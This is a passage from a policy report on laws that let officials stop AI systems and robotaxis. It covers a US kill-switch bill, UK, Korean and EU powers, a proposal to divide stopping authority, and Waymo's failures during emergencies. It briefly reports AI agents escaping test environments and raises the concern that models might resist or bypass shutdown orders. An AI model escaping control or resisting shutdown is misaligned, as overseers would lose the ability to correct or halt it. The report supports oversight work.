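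The revenue condition can delay coverage even after a model is released. If it applies to each model separately, a model that came out in June 2026 could not be covered before 2027, and the developer may have replaced it by then. The Secretary could avoid this by treating a developer's successive models as one technology.

Lieu's office maintains that the bill addresses the OpenAI incident, although the bill's text refers to future incidents involving "deployed" models. That claim would be much stronger if the bill were amended to state that testing ends when a system leaves its controlled environment, and to cover models before their release.

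### Consumer agents below the thresholds

Many consumer agents come from companies that earn much less than $500 million from AI and so would not be covered. Their agents may still run on a large developer's model, and an order to that developer would stop the agent along with every other product that depends on the model. If the resident's shopping agent uses a model that took less than $100 million in computing to develop, the Secretary would have no power over it.

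The bill also wouldn't help if the resident had downloaded a model and ran the agent at home. It exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary must consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, but a new definition can't make it possible to shut down copies people already have.

It is harder to say whether the bill covers a large grocery chain that runs its own agent on a covered model, because reaching $500 million depends on whether grocery sales through the agent count as revenue from the technology. Driverless cars could also fall under the bill, since its definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously. A robotaxi company would still have to reach both thresholds, and its rides would have to count as a hosted service or something similar.

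### Objections to the bill and its prospects

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) objects that the power would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Under H.R. 9917, officials can inspect a company's compliance and seek penalties, but they can't shut down a model themselves. DW also raises the concern that models may become able to bypass a switch. The bill makes interference with a shutdown a covered incident, but this only lets the Secretary issue another order, which the model might also resist.

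Businesses that rely on a model worry instead that it could suddenly become unavailable. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern. The bill directs the Secretary to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. It does not guarantee that any customer will have a backup.

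Foreign customers have even less protection, because a government they didn't elect could order their service cut off. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that other governments were becoming wary of Washington's control over US models. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

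Moran responded to the fear that the bill would hold AI back by saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and that the bill only ensures that people can still control it. That fairly describes the duty to maintain an off switch, but it describes the power to order its use less accurately.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

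### Britain's proposed power over data centres

A proposed amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have let the government shut down data centres that run AI. Labour MP Alex Sobel worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The parliamentary text, UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), lists eleven co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents.

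Under the amendment, regulations could let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running there. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The network must already be compromised, but the catastrophe need not have happened, so the government could intervene before anyone died. The amendment covers only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it shares H.R. 9917's problem with unreleased models that escape from a test.

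In other respects the British text is more complete. The Secretary of State must report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres must install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they can reopen only once they have reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. If an operator breaks these rules, officials could close its premises or turn off its systems. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

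However, shutting down a whole data centre to stop one model could also cut off a hospital's records and a bank's payments hosted in the same building. In the Commons debate on June 16, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel himself quoted the government's view that data centres underpin "almost all economic activity". The option to shut down only the AI system is better, provided the operator can tell which customer is running it.

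Members of the House of Lords renewed the call for a national shutdown power in early September, describing it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected the call on September 11. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (BBC report excerpted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Others thought a switch would solve only half the problem while British firms relied on foreign technology (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

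The government's argument is strong when a model attacks Britain from servers abroad. It is weaker when the dangerous system runs in a British data centre, and Sobel told the Commons that having data centres in the country allows the government to regulate them. A national block could also protect a British hospital that connected a faulty foreign agent to its systems, even if the agent kept working elsewhere.

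On October 19, the government proposed its own amendment instead of a shutdown power. The amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

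It was also unclear whether the bill covered consumer agents. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment in which Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones ask whether the bill's definition of a digital service includes AI agents and large language models. The bill was still before Parliament in late October.

### Emergency shutdown in South Korea

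South Korea already has such a law. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, in force since December 2020, lets the head of a central government agency request an emergency shutdown when necessary to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The request can go to anyone who develops or uses the technology or provides the service, and they must comply unless they have a justifiable reason not to.

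Article 60 has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a small company's shopping agent could fall under it. Unlike H.R. 9917, it lets officials act before an incident. But it protects only life and body, so officials could not use it against an agent that was emptying people's bank accounts. The exception for a justifiable reason also lets a company argue that it has one while the danger continues.

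Article 60 leaves most of the procedure unspecified, a common fault in AI governance instruments. Perez surveyed 40 of them from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system could resume.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission also has powers in force, but they work more like product regulation than an emergency brake. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, the kind that can perform a wide range of tasks and underlies most agents. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a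 turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, equal to 15 days of the highest penalty under H.R. 9917.

The Commission can evaluate a model before any incident and demand safeguards if it finds a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models). But an evaluation takes time, and the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, although the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. A withdrawal also covers only the EU market, so the model could keep running in the United States.

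The AI Act may also fail to cover agents that escape during tests, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought this exemption put the escaped OpenAI and Anthropic agents outside the Act. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, which could test that argument.

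## The case for dividing the authority by law

Supporters of divided authority argue that no single body is suited to every emergency. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a model from the EU market, but ordering a robotaxi away from a hydrant is a job for a fire captain, who can't tell whether a model is hiding its actions from its developer. Supporters therefore want a statute to set out who may stop what, on what evidence, for how long and with what review.

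Their main argument is that the person who notices a danger often isn't the person who can stop it safely. Perez gives the example of California's oil refineries. Under rules the state adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A worker who smells gas when the operator is elsewhere can therefore recommend a shutdown without needing to know how to do it safely.

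### Perez's four questions

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, makes the fullest case for this approach in *The Law of Stop*. He argues that any law on stopping a machine must answer four questions:

1. What is it possible to stop, at which point and how quickly?
2. Who may stop it, and under what conditions?
3. What evidence is enough to justify stopping it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

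The answers can change within a single journey. When a passenger on a modern British train pulls the alarm at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who chooses whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out. The passenger's knowledge matters in both places, but the driver decides whether to stop when stopping is more dangerous.

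This arrangement works only if somebody responds to the alarm or order. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers who pulled the alarm saw no response. About 13 people, including children, climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a fire captain in California who sends a geofence order has no guarantee of a reply until 2028, when companies will have to acknowledge such orders.

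Perez finds that the law resolves all four questions poorly for AI agents. No single party can stop an entire agent, the company that profits from it usually judges whether the danger is serious enough, and a capable model may tamper with the evidence.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez's survey covers forty instruments, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Seven of them have binding stopping requirements, and the table shows what those seven provide.

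| Instrument | Who can or must stop what | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Users' overseers can stop high-risk systems, businesses must suspend risky use, and regulators can force withdrawals | No public authority may use the built-in stop button |
| South Korea, informatization act | Any central agency head can request an emergency shutdown | No agency has the lead |
| South Korea, AI act | A minister can order a company to end a violation | An investigation must find a violation first |
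| Vietnam, AI law | Companies must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require a suspension or recall | The power normally depends on a serious incident |
| China, 2023 generative AI measures | Companies must stop producing illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service | The target is content |
| China, 2026 measures on human-like AI | Companies must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat, and regulators can order it to stop | Other kinds of AI fall outside it |
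| California, AI Transparency Act | A developer must revoke the license of a business that removes the system's ability to label its output | The system keeps running for everyone else |

The proportion is a little misleading because thirteen of the forty instruments are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires an operator to end a conversation. If those laws counted as one instrument, a quarter of the total would have binding requirements. The survey also leaves out vehicle codes, including California's section 38751.

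The omissions in the seven laws are more telling than their small number. Only the EU's act, South Korea's older act and Vietnam's law apply to an AI system while it is running. None of the seven covers the servers, processors or power supply, or specifies the order in which to stop an agent's parts. China's 2026 measures require a company to keep records after a stop, but none of the laws specifies who may allow a restart or on what evidence.

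The EU already divides the authority among the person overseeing the system, the business using it, its supplier and the national regulator. But the AI Act mostly regulates whom each must notify, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. A statute that gives several parties the power to stop a system therefore also has to coordinate their actions.

### Three duties

Perez proposes three main duties to fill these gaps. Under the first, everyone who controls a point where an agent can be stopped would have to keep a working way to stop it, and stop it when an authority orders them to. Perez lists six such points: the model, the agent's connections to tools and services, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. His study of AI incidents suggests that this duty matters most for agents.

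Several businesses may control these points for the resident's shopping agent, and if one closes a connection, the agent may try another. Perez therefore wants the businesses to agree, before anyone deploys the agent, on a binding plan for what each will do in an emergency.

The second element is an emergency power over infrastructure. The agency overseeing an AI system could order cloud companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to interrupt a specified activity if necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also have to set the conditions for a restart and name who could certify that the company had met them. Anyone affected could seek prompt review.

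H.R. 9917 lacks both the time limit and the restart conditions. Aviation offers a model for the restart conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and set no date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again.

Review does little for the people affected by an order if the agency can simply issue it again, which is another reason to require a fresh justification. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the halt because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced the order with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court held that the first ruling didn't cover the new order.

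The infrastructure power is probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because it could stop an agent whose developer was unable or unwilling to act. It would also be the hardest to use precisely, because a cloud company may not know which customer is running a particular agent and may have to cut off an entire account to be sure of stopping it.

The third duty is to share evidence. A developer knows the most about its model, but it also has the most to lose if the model is shut down. Under the EU's AI Act, a business that identifies a serious incident must tell the supplier before it tells the regulator. Perez would require it to tell both at once. He would also give the business access to the supplier's test records and, if the business presents credible evidence of danger, require the regulator to reach a reasoned decision within a set period. Outside evaluators would have an enforceable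 right to inspect models and challenge the developer's findings.

### How automated trading divides the authority

For more than a decade, financial markets have divided the authority to stop trading software among brokers, exchanges and regulators. Each has ways to intervene because a program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake.

In the United States, the first party that can stop an order is the broker, the firm that sends orders to an exchange for itself or its customers. Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. Customers can't switch off the financial controls, because the rule requires those controls to be under the broker's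 "direct and exclusive control".

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that use trading algorithms to have an off switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. The text adopted a year earlier, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), also divides authority inside the firm. Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, must at all times have access to the off switch or be able to contact someone who does, so the traders making money from an algorithm aren't the only people who can get it stopped. Before deploying an algorithm, the firm must also limit how many orders the algorithm can send and to how many venues.

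Exchanges can also stop trades. The EU's main directive on financial markets, MiFID II, requires them to be able to reject orders outside preset limits and halt trading when a price moves sharply. US exchanges also pause trading in a stock after a sharp price move. Regulators act more slowly but have broader powers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days and penalise a broker whose controls fail.

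### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed stocks, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012 because it couldn't stop its own software, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused the function's activation signal for a new type of order, so when those orders arrived, the eighth server ran the old function. It should have stopped once it had filled each order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, costing Knight an average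 of about $10 million a minute.

Knight had several chances to stop the losses. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. No control compared the orders leaving the servers with those coming in. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block an order. Knight ended up with positions totalling about $6.65 billion.

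A monitoring system showed senior staff that the positions were growing, but it could not block orders. Technicians then guessed the cause wrongly and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began to malfunction too. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's staff had the authority and ability to disconnect, but they hadn't correctly diagnosed the fault. An automatic limit wouldn't have needed a diagnosis. An exchange received orders from a licensed broker and couldn't know that Knight had already filled its customers' requests, but it could see prices moving. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. A broker's control can catch a fault before it affects the market, and an exchange's halt can limit the damage if that control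 fails.

Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for a year when Knight's failure occurred, so dividing the authority by law did not protect the firm. The rule did make it clear whom to penalise. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That was less than 3% of what the failure had cost the firm, so the loss probably did more than the penalty to persuade other brokers to check their controls.

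### Delay, overlap and blame

One objection to divided authority is that people will waste time consulting one another. The fight against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008, depended on voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers. Perez quotes one participant as saying that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

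Supporters can reply that a statute can compel cooperation, and that each holder can act on its own part of a system without waiting for the others. China grounded the 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, Europe's regulator followed on March 12, and the FAA acted on March 13. If only the FAA had been able to ground the aircraft, airlines would have kept flying it everywhere until at least March 13. The reply is weaker where a partial stop can be dangerous, such as in a refinery or on a narrow street. In those cases, the holders need to agree on a plan in advance.

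When several parties can stop a system, one party's stop can also undo another's. In July 2013, a railway engineer left a train full of crude oil on a slope in Quebec, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With the engine off, the air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and killed 47 people. A statute that divides authority therefore has to require each holder to tell the others what it has stopped and to check what depended on it.

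The third objection is that when many people can stop a machine, nobody is clearly to blame if it goes wrong. The EU's AI Act has this problem. A company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system takes over that firm's legal duties, even if that firm still runs the model and is better able to stop it.

Trading rules offer a good answer by making one party responsible for each control. Under Rule 15c3-5, a US broker may let another broker run some of its regulatory checks but remains responsible for them. EU trading firms likewise remain fully responsible when they buy software from a supplier. The US rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year, but this is a weaker safeguard. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and according to the SEC he didn't notice the mistake in the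 wording.

### Two orders for one robotaxi

Suppose that at noon a fire captain sends a robotaxi company a geofence order to keep its cars off a street for an hour. The company has until 12:02 to direct its fleet to leave. At 12:01, a police officer calls the company about a robotaxi that is between the fire engine and the hydrant with a passenger inside. The officer suspects that the passenger started the fire and wants the car to stay there.

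Section 38751 gives the captain and the officer the same powers. If the employee follows the captain's order, a suspect may ride away, but following the officer's order would keep the engine from reaching the hydrant. A rule that the latest order wins would favour the officer only because the officer called second.

A better statute would divide the decision by subject. The captain would decide which parts of the street must be clear, and the officer would decide whether the car could continue its trip. The employee could then move the car around the corner, hold it there and tell both officials where it was. Both would get what they needed, although the officer might lose sight of the car for a minute.

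This rule would fail if the officer suspected that the passenger had a bomb, because moving the car might bring the bomb closer to a crowd. The statute would also need to name someone who could settle the conflict on the spot. Fire and police services often put one incident commander in charge of a large scene, and the law could make that person's decision binding on the company. Until the commander answered, the employee's best default would probably be to clear the way for the fire engine, unless an official warned that moving the car would put lives at risk.

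## Do overrides work in real emergencies?

An incident commander can decide which order a robotaxi company should follow, but that doesn't help if nobody at the company answers. On December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars were stopping at dark traffic lights in San Francisco after a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to get cars moved. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the hotline, most of it on hold, according to a city spokesperson quoted by Futurism. The Assembly Committee on Transportation noted that the fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more.

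Section 38751 took effect six months later, so Waymo did not yet have to answer within 30 seconds. The blackout is still a well-documented case of a city trying to clear a whole fleet out of the way by going through the company that runs it.

### The blackout of December 2025

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up.

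Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account in January. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for replies. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

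Waymo's figure of 1,593 is a count of stops, but news coverage often reported it as a count of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA both gave it as more than 1,500 robotaxis. Only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so they averaged about two stops each. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo also pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

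The count gives little idea of the harm, because a car that waits two minutes on a quiet street counts the same as one that blocks an ambulance. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

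The closest thing to a timed override request that night is a series of text messages from Mayor Daniel Lurie to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and Mass Transit carried its article, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 5:46 p.m. Lurie wrote that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire on Grant Avenue. Mawakana answered his first messages with a thumbs-up emoji. At 8:24 p.m. she wrote that all the locations were clear and had been before 7 p.m., and that her staff had meant to tell him.

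If she was right, the car on Grant Avenue moved within 74 minutes, and perhaps much sooner. But the mayor waited 2 hours and 38 minutes for written confirmation, even though he had the chief executive's phone number, which a fire captain doesn't have.

Waymo has since built an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there attribute dark signals to the outage and send fewer requests for help. These are sensible fixes, but they are specific to power cuts, and cars may need help with different problems in an earthquake or a flood.

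William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without confirmation. Missy Cummings of George Mason University instead saw a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Riggs's remedy would shorten the queue but remove a check at intersections where a mistake could kill someone.

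### Seventy assistants and a sudden queue

A remote team can cope for hours and then fall behind once requests arrive faster than it can clear them. Suppose Waymo's 70 assistants each need five minutes per request. One assistant can clear 12 requests an hour, so the team can clear at most 840. If 1,000 requests arrive every hour, the queue grows by 160 an hour. After the first hour, a car that asks for help waits more than 11 minutes, even if it is in Phoenix, where the power is on.

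Waits also occur below the limit, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Call centres estimate these waits with the Erlang C formula. It uses the number of staff, N, and the workload, A, which is the number of requests arriving in an hour divided by the number one person can clear in an hour. The probability that a new request has to wait is:

P = T ÷ (S + T)

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

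T = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. S represents the situations in which at least one assistant is free, and T those in which all of them are busy. For 70 assistants who take five minutes per request on average, the formula gives these results:

| Requests per hour | Workload (A) | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
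|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 0.5% | Less than a second |
| 720 | 60 | 15% | 4 seconds |
| 780 | 65 | 44% | 26 seconds |
| 820 | 68.3 | 78% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| More than 840 | More than 70 | The formula no longer applies | Keeps growing |

When requests rise by only 5%, from 780 to 820 an hour, the average wait becomes more than five times as long. A company could therefore respond quickly on every ordinary day and still be close to failure.

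The numbers are illustrative, not a reconstruction of the blackout. Waymo's account to the commission doesn't give the number of requests. Five minutes is probably too long for confirming that a traffic light is off. If an assistant needed only 30 seconds, the team could clear 8,400 requests an hour. But the formula assumes that requests arrive independently, and in a power cut many cars send requests at once, so real waits could be longer than those in the table. Staffing may not have been the only cause. According to LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson also blamed the outage's effect on local connectivity.

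Waymo told the city's supervisors that the same surge delayed answers on the hotline. Officials therefore waited longest to get through when the streets were most blocked. Waymo says it now ranks problems by urgency, so a call about a blocked fire engine should be answered before a car's request for help with a traffic light. It has also improved its staffing for major incidents, but at the March 2026 hearing it could not say how many people it had added.

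Goodall (2024) applied the formula to the whole United States in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, a study of how governments might use automated cars to confine people to their homes. He assumed that all driving was automated and that each car needed help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California disengaged in 2018. If each request took five minutes, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the entire country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, and if they all needed a remote driver at once, there would be far too few operators nationwide.

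The shortage is most serious if each car needs someone to drive it all the way home. If five minutes of help were enough to free a car, all 19,072 operators working at once could free all of Boston's cars in about 40 minutes. That is still too slow for a fire, and it would leave nobody to help cars anywhere else. Newer software may need help less often on ordinary days than the 2018 rate suggests, but that would let companies employ fewer operators, which would make the shortage worse on the day every car needed one.

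### Robotaxis stuck on the Fourth of July

During the blackout, most of the stopped cars could drive away once somebody answered. On July 4, 2026, three days after section 38751 took effect, many of Waymo's cars had nowhere to drive. More than 100,000 people had come to the northern edge of San Francisco to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Some ran out of charge while idling and had to be towed. Waymo declined to say how many cars had problems.

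Most of the other vehicles in the jam had human drivers, and they couldn't get out either. One passenger told KQED that her city bus had moved less than a block in 45 minutes. A faster phone line or a larger remote team would have made little difference to a robotaxi stuck behind that bus.

But the robotaxis also made the jam worse. In a letter to California's transportation secretary a few weeks later, Lurie wrote that autonomous vehicles had got stuck in travel lanes and stopped traffic on key streets, trapping the city's shuttle buses. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that he wanted companies to prove their cars could handle large crowds before deploying them. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches. KQED also quoted Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, who said that when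 the car at the front of a line gets confused, those behind it become "paperweights" and block the road. An assistant who frees a car further back in such a line can't get it moving until somebody frees the one at the front.

### From a geofence order to an empty street

An order to clear an area passes through six stages, and something outside the company's control can go wrong at each one. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026), an unsigned article, describes a similar sequence.

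| Stage | What has to happen | What the company can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Composing | An official decides to clear an area and describes it | How soon the official acts and how accurate the description is |
| Receiving | The message reaches the company, and someone or something there reads it | The official's phone and network |
| Finding vehicles | The company identifies its cars in the area and those heading there | Cars that have lost their connection |
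| Sending routes | Each car receives an instruction to leave or stay out | Mobile coverage in a crowd or a power cut |
| Driving out | The cars leave | Traffic, barriers, pedestrians and fire hoses |
| Confirming | The company checks that the cars have gone and tells the official | Cars that can't report where they are |

The company has the most control over the middle of this sequence. It can keep an up-to-date map of its fleet and prepare software that turns an address into a boundary. It can also send instructions to every car without waiting for an assistant to handle each car individually. The two-minute rule covers this part, from when the company receives the message to when it instructs the fleet.

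The cars stuck at the Fourth of July fireworks are good evidence that the fifth stage can fail completely even if the company does everything right. Live in the Future goes further, arguing that all six stages must finish within 120 seconds and that the Fourth of July proved this impossible. But it misreads the rule, and nobody sent a geofence order that night.

Timing therefore matters. An order at 9 p.m. to leave a street that is already full may free no cars, while the same order at 7 p.m. could keep most of them from entering. But officials may not be able to send it that early, because a planned fireworks show probably isn't an emergency under section 38751. If a spectator later had a heart attack, officials could send the order, but the robotaxis would already be stuck.

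At the March hearing, San Francisco's fire and emergency management departments recommended speeding up the early stages by linking their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, so that the cars would stay away from emergency scenes. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said he couldn't commit to that at the meeting. Since July the company has had to act on geofence messages, but a direct link would still save an employee from reading and re-entering each one.

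According to Live in the Future, no official had issued a geofence order under the new law by about July 22, three weeks after it took effect, so there were no real response times to measure. A city could run drills, first on an empty street at night and then in heavy traffic, and time each stage separately to find the delays. If the instruction went out in 20 seconds but the cars took 15 minutes to leave, adding staff to the phone line would not solve the problem.

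### The ambulance in Austin

On March 1, 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting at a bar in Austin, Texas. A police officer moved the car by hand. AI Directory puts the ambulance's delay at about two minutes, while Live in the Future reports that the officer spent several minutes moving the car before returning to the scene. Both could be right if the ambulance got past before the officer finished.

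The officer's override worked without a hotline or a remote assistant, but it took the officer away from a shooting. Live in the Future also cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six emergencies up to March in which first responders had to take control of Waymo vehicles. During the San Francisco blackout, first responders manually moved two cars, while Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved about 60 others. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, objected to first responders becoming "default roadside assistance".

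Fire crews still need manual access so they can move a car themselves when remote help fails. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told supervisors that firefighters can't always reach Waymo by phone and that its remote staff sometimes can't move the car.

Austin police also complained that Waymo's cars often don't respond to officers' hand signals, although the company had told them the cars would. This weakens the case for relying on hand signals instead of remote overrides. The complaints concern the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, though future software may follow the signals better.

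### NHTSA's letter to the companies

In a July 8 letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison described cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The letter doesn't name a company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) said Waymo was clearly the target.

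Morrison wanted cars that recognise an emergency and get out of the way without anyone telling them to, rather than a better override. That would save the fire captain a phone call for every car. It would also help before anyone has taken charge of the scene and can send orders.

On June 20 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene because it couldn't detect heavy smoke, and in July the company recalled all 105 of its vehicles to address the fault, Live in the Future reports. A geofence order could have kept the car away, but only if an official had sent one before the car arrived.

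NHTSA planned to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. Its letter set no standard for an acceptable solution and did not ask the companies to publish their proposals. NHTSA did warn in the letter that it would keep using its enforcement powers against developers that failed to address significant safety concerns. Without a measurable target, such as a maximum number of blocked emergency vehicles per million miles, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the companies have done enough. San Francisco officials have already described "backsliding" after earlier improvements. The head of the city's fire department said that Waymo's cars were now frequently blocking fire station exits.

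### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

The broadest evidence on stopping AI systems is Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop a coding scheme and applied it to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. He settled disagreements between the models under rules he had fixed before resolving the full set.

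In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. Perez counted only stops that interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a product afterwards didn't qualify. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez classified the incident as having no stop.

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from technical mechanisms inside the system. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76, orders by agencies or executives for 58, court orders for 41, and cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers for 34.

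Among the incidents that nobody stopped, Perez found 632 in which a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology for it. How often each was missing depended heavily on the type of system.

| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
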